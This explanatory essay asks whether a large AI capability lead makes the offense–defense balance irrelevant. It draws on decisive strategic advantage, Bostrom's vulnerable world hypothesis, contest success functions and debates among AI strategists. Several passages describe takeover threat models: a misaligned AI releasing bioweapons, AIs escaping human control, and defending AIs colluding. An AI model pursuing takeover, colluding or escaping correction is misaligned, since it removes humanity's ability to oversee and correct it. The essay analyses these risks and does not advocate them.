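# Whether a large enough AI capability lead makes the offense–defense balance irrelevant

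## The claim and the terms it uses

Several AI developers in the United States openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all mental tasks, and some actors in other countries want such systems too (*Demonstrating Restraint*, 2026). They probably won't all succeed at once, so much of the writing on AI strategy asks what the first to succeed could do with its lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls one family of answers the "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI becomes so superior that it can easily neutralise its opponents' defences. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mentions writers who think that getting first to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, could let a state or even a non-state actor take over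 the world. *Demonstrating Restraint* says it is deeply uncertain how technically possible this is.

The offense–defense balance is whether the technology of the day makes it easier to attack or to defend, a question military thinkers have long asked. The claim is that a big enough lead in AI makes this balance irrelevant, because the leader can defend against any attack, or stop it before it starts, whichever side the technology favours. Strategists often describe the situation by the size of the lead, the speed of takeoff, and the offense–defense balance. If the claim holds, the balance matters mainly when the lead is small.

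### How far ahead, and how fast

A capability lead is how far the most advanced AI actor is ahead of some other actor. The lead can be measured in time, in performance, or in what the AI can do in the world. If one person starts learning Spanish a year before another, she is a year ahead. She may also score twenty points higher on a test, and she may be able to hold down a job in Madrid while the other struggles to order lunch. These measures don't have to move together. A year's head start makes a large difference to test scores when both are beginners and hardly any once both have studied for a decade.

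An AI lead can similarly exist in some respects and not others. RAND, the American research institute, compares competing blocs on three counts: the quality of their AI technology, the breadth of its use across the economy, and their stock of machines and money. A laboratory with the best model and no factories leads only on the first. The size of a lead also depends on the competitor. One company could be three months ahead of its closest competitor and ten years ahead of a small group working with old, freely available models.

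Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. The idea that this might happen quickly goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing even more intelligent machines, so the process could repeat and leave humans far behind. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a series of essays on how an actor might come to dominate the world with AI, defines a fast takeoff as one that takes hours to weeks and a slow one as one that takes months to years. Pimpale expects the current way of building language models to lead to a slow takeoff.

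Much of the effect of takeoff speed comes through the size of the lead. Two cars ten minutes apart on a road are 5 kilometres apart if both travel at 30 kilometres an hour, and 20 kilometres apart at 120. A fast takeoff likewise turns a short gap in time into a wide gap in ability. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* did much to spread the dominance view, thinks a lead of months could be decisive in a rapid takeoff, since months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. In a slow takeoff, Pimpale expects several projects to be improving at the same time, with none massively ahead.

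### The offense–defense balance

The offense–defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending, usually measured by how much one side must spend to offset a given amount of spending by the other. For example, the balance favours a bicycle's owner if a thief needs a £400 power tool to open a £60 lock, but it favours the thief if a £15 pair of bolt cutters is enough.

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the offense–defense balance its modern form in a 1978 article, which *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) calls the classic work on the topic. Jervis wanted to know why states that only want to be safe so often frighten one another into arming, and when they can avoid it. Part of his answer was whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces for attack. He treated as a separate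 question whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow. For a state with an AI lead, the first question governs how well it can defend itself, and the second governs what it gains by moving first.

Later scholars defined the balance in terms of spending. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001) defines its narrow, technological version as the amount that a state must invest in offence to offset an adversary's investment in defence. Cannon shifted the balance towards the attacker, because an army without them had to choose between a long siege of a castle and an infantry assault over the moat. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann) defines the balance as the cost of the forces that an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces that the defender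 has deployed. If a defender has spent 100 million on a border and the attacker needs 300 million to break through, the ratio is three, which favours the defender. A new weapon that cuts the attacker's cost to 50 million lowers the ratio to one half.

Lynn-Jones sketched a way to measure the balance. Each year the US Army would give a defending commander at its main training ground a fixed sum to spend on any conventional weapons at market prices, and give the attacking commander more and more money until the attacker won, say, 70 or 90 per cent of the mock battles. The attacker's sum at that point would be that year's balance. Nobody seems to have run the exercise, but it shows that the balance compares efforts under fixed conditions. Van Evera's measure does too, since it is the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a target *with comparable resources*. The claim about AI leads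 concerns actors who are very far from equal, so it is not about the fight between equals that the balance describes.

What counts as success for the attacker matters as much as the money. Lynn-Jones reports that most offense–defense theorists think nuclear weapons moved the balance strongly towards defence, because a state that can still retaliate after an attack is almost impossible to conquer. Some writers on AI strategy treat the same weapons as the clearest case of technology that favours attack, because a country can do very little to block a large launch. The two groups reach different conclusions because the theorists are asking whether an attacker can take and keep territory, while the AI strategists are asking whether it can destroy cities.

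It is risky to talk about "the" balance at all. Van Evera's net balance adds together military technology and doctrine, geography, social structure and diplomacy, and Lynn-Jones shows that this sum can give odd results. Before the Second World War, Germany overrated the attacker's diplomatic prospects while other powers overrated the military strength of defence. Van Evera let these errors cancel and scored the beliefs of the time as close to reality, though nearly all of them were wrong. Lynn-Jones concluded that scholars should stop trying to define a single balance, since it can differ between the whole world, a region and a pair of states. It is safer to define the balance for one kind of attack and one pair of actors, as the following sections do. A tank assault across a river, an intrusion into a hospital's network and the release of a pathogen by a weak actor each have their own balance.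 The last of these is the main proposed counterexample to the claim. Any overall figure is an average of such balances, so it is of little use to a defender when the attacker chooses how to attack.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The usual term for the largest kind of lead, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A participant in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on the book, quoted its definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom's earlier note *What is a Singleton?* (2005) gives a better idea of what domination involves. It uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat, from inside or outside, to its own existence and supremacy, and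 could control the major features of its domain. It need not be a tyrant, and might leave most of life alone.

Whether a technology gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage depends on the circumstances. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but would not be enough today. The entry also warns that domination may be a much higher bar than the ability to threaten destruction. Recent authors have added a condition on time. *Demonstrating Restraint* uses the term to mean the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely.

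Bostrom separates having a decisive advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale combines the two, counting an advantage as decisive only if the actor has both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. By this definition, a bioweapon that killed 99 per cent of humanity and spared a chosen few might be a decisive advantage for a terrorist group but not for a democracy, which would never use it. Risk also matters, and one participant in Grace's reading group thought that the United States of the 1940s would probably have turned down a gamble with even odds of world hegemony and destruction.

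In another respect Pimpale's definition is looser than Bostrom's, since it asks for control over rivals' technology and not over the world. An enforceable treaty that set up one joint AI project, with heavy punishment for countries that defected, would satisfy it without a shot. (Pimpale does argue that an actor in this position would come to dominate the world eventually.)

### Stating the claim

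A threshold lead is the smallest lead at which the leader can limit the harm from a given kind of attack to a stated level. The claim is that such a threshold exists for any kind of attack, whether the technology favors offense or defense, and that a leader could exceed it in practice. The leader could limit the harm by defending, which means blocking or surviving the attack, or by preempting, which means disabling the attacker, or denying it the means to attack, beforehand.

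On the defending route, the leader is supposed to stop attacks by outspending the attacker. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the attacker spends more than *r* times what the defender spends, so that *r* is the offense–defense balance for that attack and a small *r* favours the attacker. A leader that spends *k* times as much as its rival can then block the attack if *k* is at least 1/*r*. If *r* is one half, the leader has to spend twice as much as the attacker, and if *r* is one hundredth, a hundred times as much. So for any given balance, some lead is large enough. This is weaker than the claim that one lead is large enough for every balance, which is false here. The balance still determines how large a lead is needed, so it becomes irrelevant only to a leader who already has that lead.

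The calculation also assumes that a lead in AI is equivalent to having more money, and that *r* stays fixed however much both sides spend. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formal model, from *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, the balance can change as investment grows.

Preemption ranges from force to negotiation. At one end, the leader destroys a rival's forces or, in the dominance doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe, stops all other AI programmes by threat or war. At the other end, a coalition that is visibly winning offers its rivals terms that include giving up the race, as Aschenbrenner proposes. Preemption by force is itself an attack, so a technology that makes defence hard may make preemption easy. Someone might therefore expect either defence or preemption to be open to the leader, whether the balance favours defence or offence.

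### What "irrelevant" can mean

People who call the balance irrelevant to a leader could be making any of three statements:

- The leader prevails whatever the balance. It wins any conflict and keeps its position, perhaps at a terrible price.
- Nobody suffers a catastrophe whatever the balance. This needs a number, such as ten million deaths, and it covers people outside the leader's borders.
- The leader's best strategy is the same whatever the balance. It can choose what to do without first finding out which side the technology favours.

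A leader can prevail and still fail to prevent catastrophe. By Bostrom's definition, a singleton can stop threats to its existence and supremacy, but an epidemic that killed fifty million people in countries it had no interest in might threaten neither. The claim that a leader would prevail is therefore the easiest of these statements to establish, and evidence for it is only weak evidence about how many people would die.

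The balance can also matter for strategy without affecting outcomes. Suppose a leader can keep everyone safe by building defences when the technology favours defence and by striking first when it favours attack. The balance would not change how many people died, but the leader would have to know it to choose the right plan, and a mistake could be disastrous. The balance can also affect outcomes without changing the best strategy, since striking first might be the best available plan under every balance but fail more often under some. Each piece of evidence on large leads therefore has to be assessed against each statement separately.

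The answer bears on whether a single actor should try to end the danger from AI, a question that divides people who work on AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, coined the term "pivotal act" for using an aligned AI, one that reliably pursues the goals its makers intended, to unilaterally halt all competing and potentially unsafe AI projects. If a large lead protects everyone whatever the offense–defense balance, one actor could in principle gain such a lead, act once and end the danger. If it doesn't, many governments and companies have to build defences, agreements and controls over years, whoever is ahead, and an actor that neglects this work to widen its lead may leave everyone less safe, including itself.

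## Strategic arguments that a leader can defend against or preempt any attack

Nobody has yet held an AI lead as large as the claim requires, so the case for it starts with strategic argument. The argument is that a leader can defend itself where technology favours defence, disarm its rivals first where technology favours attack, and outspend everyone where the two are evenly matched. The leader therefore seems to have a workable strategy whatever the offense–defense balance.

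A lead can also change the offense–defense balance that the leader faces. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an article from the newsletter AI Frontiers, uses a Cold War example in which a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defender spends ten dollars to offset each dollar of attack. But a nation that automated most of its weapons design and production could cut its own costs while its enemies' costs stayed the same. If its interceptors cost $500,000 each, it would spend only fifty cents to offset each dollar.

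Under the dominance doctrine, such advantages would also arrive together and grow. In the version Amadori and colleagues describe, AI takes over AI research, so whoever reaches that point first extends its lead at an accelerating rate. The leader's AI then designs missile defences, drone swarms and cyberweapons that could disable a rival's means of retaliation. Some of these serve defence and others preemption, so a leader with all of them could use whichever worked.

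This argument's weak step is inferring that the leader can disarm its rivals because attack is easy. Cities are large and fixed, while the weapons and people that threaten them may be small and well hidden. A technology can make it easy to kill everyone in a city without helping anyone find the person who plans to do it. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles are the familiar example of hidden weapons. Two researchers whom Luisa Rodriguez interviewed think that a rival with a secure second strike (the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack) can limit even a state with a massive AI lead. Whether the leader can block an attack is therefore a separate question from whether it can find the attacker in time.

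| | The leader finds attackers in time | Attackers stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **The leader can block the attack** | Defend or preempt | Defend |
| **The leader cannot block the attack** | Preempt | Neither works |

The two-route argument succeeds only if the leader can defend against or preempt every attack. An attacker with good hiding places can escape both, and AI itself is easy to hide. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. A leader may not know how far ahead it is. It might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already broken into its networks.

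Preemption is harder when there are many attackers, because the leader has to find every one. A leader that can neither block attacks nor find its enemies can still threaten to punish them afterwards, but this does not deter people who are willing to die. Small groups of fanatics can be hidden, numerous and suicidal all at once, while a state with a capital city and an army seldom is.

### The attacker's choice of front

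Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act uses the example of a hostile superintelligence that builds nanotechnological weapons for a few hundred dollars. Humans could not defeat it once it was running, so they would have to stop anyone from switching it on. The example depends on three properties of the imagined conflict, and preemption would be less necessary without them.

The weapons in the example are offense-dominant, meaning they beat any available defence. If people could build protective nanotechnology just as easily, defending would make at least as much sense as striking first.

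The conflict also rewards intelligence more than material resources. Imagine two AIs that command fleets of drones, one with an intelligence of 100 on some scale and the other with 150. If the less intelligent AI needs only a few extra drones to win, material resources matter most, and humans, who start out with nearly all the factories and weapons, are in a strong position. If it needs thousands, an opponent that is even slightly smarter is very dangerous.

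Finally, the start-up costs are low. Nuclear weapons are also offense-dominant, but they require scarce uranium and a difficult production process, and only about nine states have them. Governments have some chance of enforcing a ban on a weapon that is expensive and hard to build in secret, but very little chance if anybody can make it in a shed.

Preemption is therefore necessary if at least one way of fighting favours either offence or intelligence and an attacker can develop it cheaply or quietly. One is enough because the attacker chooses the front. If defence wins at sea, in the air and online but loses in biology, a sensible attacker will use biology, so the defender's worst front determines the overall balance. New technology also keeps opening new fronts, as when longbows and firearms ended the dominance of armoured knights, so a defender who is safe everywhere this year may not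 be safe next year.

Some people argue that if no front favoured attackers, many reasonably well-aligned AIs could defeat attacks by even the most powerful system in the world. This holds only if that system is just a little more capable than the second best and the defending AIs do not collude with each other. So a large lead can remove the safety that a favourable balance would otherwise give everyone except the leader.

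The war in Ukraine does not fit the argument about fronts well, since Russia could choose among many avenues of attack and still failed to crush Ukraine. German submarines severely restricted Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany still lost. Perhaps strongly offense-dominant weapons are rare, or decide only one part of a war. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly suggests that an AI that could accurately simulate a land battle might find the route through a well-prepared defence with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy.

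The usual reply is that aggressors normally want to take things, not destroy them. If Russia had wanted to annihilate Ukraine, its nuclear weapons would have been enough. People also tend to remember closely fought wars, because lopsided ones end quickly or never start. This is a fair defence of the argument as it applies to destruction, but it concedes much of the argument as it applies to conquest. The attacker's choice of front is therefore a serious problem for a leader that wants to prevent mass death, and a smaller one for a leader that only wants to stay in power.

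The argument that an attacker can choose the front is about humanity facing something smarter than itself. A leader faces less capable attackers, so it should win on any front where intelligence beats resources. The fronts that remain dangerous are those where attacking takes few resources, offense has the advantage, and it matters little which side is smarter. Releasing a pathogen that somebody else has already designed might be one example.

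The earlier calculation, in which the leader had to spend 1/*r* times as much as the attacker to block an attack, can be extended to an attacker who chooses among several fronts. The attacker can put its whole budget into any one front, so the leader must spend 1/*r* times that budget on every front. With ten fronts at *r* = 1, the leader needs ten times the attacker's budget. If *r* falls to one hundredth on just one of them, it needs 109 times the attacker's budget, with 100 of that going to the one front. A leader with a large enough budget can still defend them all.

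No budget is large enough to protect the leader if some domain cannot be defended, or if the leader does not know that the domain exists. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an EA Forum post, calls this the "single domain theorem": if the attacker can win in one domain that is sufficient for a takeover, the defences in every other domain are useless. This is closer to a definition than a theorem, but it identifies what a defending leader would have to rule out. Better AI should help the leader find such domains before its enemies do, but the leader would struggle to know when it had found them all.

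### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if a technology enabled a kind of attack that nobody could stop. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

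The main illustration is a story about "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too. Governments might have confiscated all the glass and batteries they could find, but extortionists, nihilists and curious people would still have destroyed many cities.

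Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

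Vulnerabilities like easy nukes depend on how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead use that year to make a germ that kills billions, Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably be gone within a few years.

In a "safe first strike" scenario, the danger comes from powerful states. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track, nuclear weapons were easier to destroy with other nuclear weapons, and launches were very hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have survived relatively unharmed, so fear alone could have started a war. These conditions would be ideal for a leader seeking to preempt an attack, but a rival that could still strike would have the same reason to go first.

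Bostrom finds that gentler remedies offer only partial protection. Stopping all research is unrealistic, censorship only delays the danger, and threats of punishment do not deter the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a given black ball would need one of them to ruin civilisation or many thousands, and halving their number makes a difference only if the total happens to be just above what is needed. If the number needed could lie anywhere across five orders of magnitude, halving covers about 6 per cent of that range.

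The remaining options are preventive policing good enough to stop virtually anyone from carrying out a forbidden act, and global governance strong enough to bind states. Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would mainly require policing, while a safe first strike would mainly require governance. A germ that could kill billions would require both, since a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else.

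The police would have to stop almost every attacker. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which makes at least 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If all of them tried and the police caught 99.9 per cent, about eight would get through, and the chance of stopping every one would be about 1 in 3,000. To have an even chance of stopping them all, the police could miss no more than about one attacker in 11,500. Civilisation could survive the loss of eight cities, but one successful attack with a pathogen that spreads around the world might be enough to destroy it.

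Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers respond to anything suspicious. It would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. An AI leader would be well placed to build it.

A leader therefore could not preempt weak actors from a distance, the way it might bomb a rival's data centre. It would have to use its lead to carry out surveillance and enforcement in every country, including friendly ones. Bostrom accepts that, as far as this hypothesis is concerned, one superpower could in theory be enough if it were dominant enough to impose such a scheme on the rest of the world in an emergency. But the system would take years to build, and the warning might come only days or hours before the system was needed, so even a leader with a very large lead in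 AI could be too late.

In a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that ever smaller groups are becoming able to do ever more damage. People often warn that guns, germs, planes and hacking have this effect, but Hanson has not seen a data series that shows such a trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equal in lethality per dollar, and that heavier weapons need large support teams. One commenter replied that someone who steals a weapon doesn't pay for its development. Hanson also worries that extreme scenarios are a bad basis for policy, because people can describe equally extreme ones about too much government.

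The historical record is good evidence against a steady rise in the destructive power of individuals, but it is weaker evidence about what AI will make possible. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that people rarely find dangerous new weapons by chance. They find them by understanding the world better and searching in the right place, which advanced AI should help them do. Nielsen also observes that the danger of a technology depends on circumstances as well as physics. For example, whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems respond to it. People may therefore be able to make the world less vulnerable without watching everyone.

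### Armour for everyone

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for this approach in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). "AI 2027" is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025 as their best guess about how superhuman AI will arrive. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI that already controls much of the world releases a dozen bioweapons in 2030 and kills nearly everyone.

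Buterin objects that the scenario has the leader's capabilities grow rapidly while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though it also has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters, germicidal lamps and sensors that detect new viruses. He expects computer security to favour defence in the long run too, because software developers could use an excellent bug-finding AI to fix flaws before release. Defences would not have to be perfect, since an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack with a high chance of partly failing.

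Defence works only if the leading AI does not already run every country's police and defences, cannot hack them all at once, and does not control information so completely that nobody tries to resist. Buterin concludes that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. People who think a large lead makes the offense–defense balance irrelevant could agree with this, but they expect the leader to protect everyone. Buterin sees a dominant leader as a source of danger and would rather spread AI widely enough to keep a balance of power. He wants defence to do more to protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") and less to pursue every attacker ("hunt down all the wolves").

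Kokotajlo (2025), in comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that by the time of the attack there would be no independent second-strongest AI to install the filters. The leading companies would have merged with their competitors, bought them or driven them out of business. Any remaining rival might be six months behind, which Kokotajlo thinks is probably too much during such a fast takeoff, because the stronger AI could find a strategy the weaker one had missed or sabotage its countermeasures. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that.

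Tom Davidson, who also took part in the discussion, thought a six-month delay looked fine, because building physical infrastructure would take the attacker years as well. Yudkowsky doubted that defences would arrive in time, and asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the psychoses that AI can induce. Buterin calls both Kokotajlo's scenario and his own reply to it speculative. The disagreement depends largely on how much progress a fast takeoff can produce in a few months.

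Kokotajlo also made two points that hold at any takeoff speed. The first is that resisting an attack is different from winning a war. France might make its power grid immune to hacking and still lose to an enormous army of robots. The second is that armour is not always feasible. Societies deal with murder by hunting down murderers, because nobody could live in body armour. The analogy is a good argument for some preemption, but policing can fail to prevent many murders and still succeed, because each murderer usually kills very few people.

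Spreading defensive AI can also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that work on defence can speed up attacks, since criminals can use the same tools that defenders use to find software vulnerabilities. It cites one study suggesting that biology currently favours the attacker and that AI may increase that advantage.

### Threats that a leader cannot copy

Another argument for the leader's safety is that it can copy its rivals' strategies. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out the reasoning in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. If every strategy that gains the AI influence over the long-run future is also open to a group of humans with the same resources, humans can divide into 99 such groups, each of which should do as well as the AI. Humanity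 then keeps about 99 per cent of the influence. By the same reasoning, a leader with most of the world's resources could copy any plan a weaker rival used to catch up, and would keep its share.

Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, and lists eleven ways it might fail. The most important is that humans may be unable to build AI that is both smart and aligned, and so lack an equivalent of the rival's best tool. Several others involve threats of destruction. An AI that does not need air, food or ecosystems can threaten to release an engineered plague, and humans gain little by threatening it with the same plague. A minority with 1 per cent of resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it receives half of everything, and the majority cannot copy the threat because it wants the world to survive. Reckless actors can also pursue productive but dangerous projects that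 careful ones avoid. Christiano thinks this matters less, because deliberate attempts to kill everyone are a more likely cause of extinction.

Copying is therefore much stronger support for the claim that a leader will prevail than for the claim that nobody will suffer a catastrophe. Christiano adds that a large coalition does not have to copy its enemies, since it can stop a minority from doing harm. This is another case of preemption, which works only if the coalition finds the minority in time.

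### Controlling the AI and being willing to use it

These arguments assume that the leader's AI does what the leader wants. According to Amadori and colleagues, this assumption separates the dominance doctrine from the "extinction doctrine", whose adherents also expect very powerful AI soon but think humanity will lose control of it. If those adherents are right, the lead would belong to the AI rather than the people who built it, and a larger lead would make things worse because nobody else could resist. Kokotajlo thinks the world might tolerate some misaligned AIs as long as they are not the most powerful.

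The leader has to control its AI well enough to rely on it in a crisis. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that powerful, well-behaved AIs would in many scenarios fail to stop out-of-control ones, partly because offence is easier, the well-behaved AIs have too few resources, and humans would not trust them enough. Checking each action before the AI can take it may make the defence too slow, but if the leader stops checking, it gives up the control that keeps it safe. Byrnes thinks the only feasible remedies may be extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or relying on friendly AIs that humans can no longer correct.

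Racing for a bigger lead can also weaken control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a race rewards speed over caution and makes safety research less likely to succeed. They also question whether the winner could dominate the losers.

The leader must also be willing to preempt an attack, and it may not be allowed to. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* compares a defensive AI to a private security company, a police force and an army. A private security company has few legal powers outside its clients' own systems. A police force can act only within its territory and after someone has broken a law, so it could not stop an AI that gained power entirely by legal means. An army can act abroad, but other states may treat its actions as acts of war. An attacker faces none of these restrictions. A government could pass more permissive laws,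 but it would need public support before the attack that justified them. Bostrom expects that after the ruin of a few great cities many people would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, but without such a warning the will to act may never develop.

Many people would be right to object to the powers that preemption requires. Bostrom concedes that universal surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government in the wrong hands might never allow anyone to try something better. One safeguard would be a system that works only when several independent parties give permission, though he leaves open how likely anyone is to build one. Some defenders of a monopoly on advanced AI answer that it would make goods so abundant that a few altruists among the rulers could cheaply give everyone a very good life, but everyone else would then depend on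 the generosity of a few people they could not remove.

The prospect of such a monopoly can also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. *Demonstrating Restraint* uses "trampling" to mean the United States using a decisive advantage to undermine another country's survival. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, governments that expect an adversary's AI to give it such an advantage have an incentive to go to war before the adversary gains it, especially if the adversary cannot credibly promise not to dominate them. A leader that relies on preemption for its safety will find it very hard to make that promise credible.

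## How large a lead has to be in models of conflict

Strategic argument can suggest that some lead would protect its holder, but not how large that lead would have to be. Economists and political scientists put numbers on such questions with a contest success function, a formula that gives the expected success of an attack from what the attacker and the defender each invest. If the attacker invests *A* and the defender invests *D*, then

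E[*S*] = *F*(*A*, *D*)

where *S* is some measure of success, such as the territory the attacker takes or the number of missiles that land, and E[*S*] is its average value. The investments can be sums of money or amounts of capability. An AI lead enters the formula as a larger *D*, because a defender whose tools find software flaws ten times as fast has in effect ten times the staff.

### Ratios and gaps

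Economists use these formulas for lawsuits, lobbying, advertising and sport as well as for war. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, review the main ones. The most common gives the attacker's chance of winning as

*A*^μ / (*A*^μ + *D*^μ)

The number μ measures how much the outcome depends on effort rather than luck. When μ is close to zero the contest is a lottery, and when μ is very large the larger investor nearly always wins. If a leader invests ten times as much as the attacker, the attacker's chance of winning is 24 per cent when μ is one half, 9 per cent when μ is 1, and 1 per cent when μ is 2.

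Under the formula, to hold the attacker's chance to 1 per cent, the leader must invest about 10 times as much as the attacker if μ is 2, 99 times as much if μ is 1, and 9,801 times as much if μ is one half. In draft notes on AI and the offense–defense balance, the economist Tom Cunningham works out the same curve for the case where one side's effort is more effective than the other's. If a dollar of attack is as effective as ten dollars of defense and μ is 1, the leader must invest 990 times as much as the attacker instead of 99. The offense–defense balance therefore multiplies the lead that the leader needs, and no finite lead reduces the attacker's chance to zero.

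Another standard formula depends on the gap between the two investments and not on their ratio:

1 / (1 + e^(μ(*D* − *A*)))

If μ is 0.1, an attacker who invests 1 against a leader's 10 has a 29 per cent chance of winning, but one who invests 10 against a leader's 100 has a chance of about one in 8,000. The lead is tenfold both times, so the ratio formula would give the attacker the same chance. The offense–defense balance also matters much less than under the ratio formula. If the technology multiplies the attacker's odds by ten, the leader can cancel this out with 23 extra units of effort, whether it already invests 100 units or a million.

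So the claim that the balance stops mattering to a rich enough leader is nearly true under the gap formula and false under the ratio formula. The evidence doesn't settle which formula is closer to real wars. Jia and Skaperdas found few studies that try to estimate these formulas from data, and the best data set on battles covers 1600 to 1989, but most of its battles lasted a day or less. Economists often prefer the ratio formula because it is easier to work with.

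### The threshold lead as a measure of the balance

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe define two measures of the balance that work for any contest success function.

Ratio-for-success is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment with which the attacker could expect some chosen level of success, *s*:

*R*(*D*) = *D* / (the smallest *A* for which *F*(*A*, *D*) = *s*)

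Suppose a museum spends $1 million a year on security, and a gang would have to spend $50,000 to have an even chance of stealing a painting. The ratio-for-success is $1 million divided by $50,000, or 20, and a higher ratio would mean that theft was easier. This ratio is also the museum's threshold lead, because the gang's chance stays below a half as long as the museum spends more than 20 times as much as the gang.

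Success-from-a-ratio gives the harm for a given lead. If the defender invests *D*, which is *q* times as much as the attacker, it is *F*(*D*/*q*, *D*). For the museum, this might be the gang's chance of success when the museum spends ten times as much as the gang.

Both measures depend on *D*, so the balance can change even when the technology doesn't. For example, a wall along half a border is almost useless because the attacker can walk round it, while a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much. The threshold lead can therefore rise or fall as a conflict grows. Lynn-Jones's older definition doesn't allow for this, because it implies that if an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence, $6 million will overcome $2 million.

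### Why growing effort can favour attack first and defence later

Garfinkel and Dafoe model an invasion across a front that the attacker can cross at several places. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker masses at a few places. The attacker needs more troops than the defender at any one place, and only so many troops can be useful there.

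In a simple example, a front has ten places, each with room for one division from each side, and an attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through. The defender spreads its force evenly. If both sides have one division, the attacker sends all of it against a tenth of a division, loses a fifth of its strength, and gets 0.8 of a division through. With two or three divisions each, 1.2 get through, and with four each, 0.8 do. With five each, none do, because the defender has half a division in every place, enough to stop a full one. More attacking troops would not help, because only one division can attack at each place.

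The defender has then reached saturation, the point at which it covers every way in. Before that point, growth on both sides mainly helps the attacker exploit gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the whole pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and show that four conditions together are enough to produce it:

- Where the defender covers a way in as fully as it can, an attack there achieves almost nothing.
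- With enough investment, the defender can cover every way in to that extent.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a place that it covers much better than the defender does.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and does real harm if it succeeds anywhere.

The defender's ability to cover every way in is the condition most likely to fail, and missile defence is an example. Suppose *A* missiles fly at a ship that fires *D* interceptors, shared equally among them. Each interceptor has a probability *P* of destroying its missile, and each surviving missile has a probability *Q* of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is

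E[*S*] = *Q* · *A* · (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

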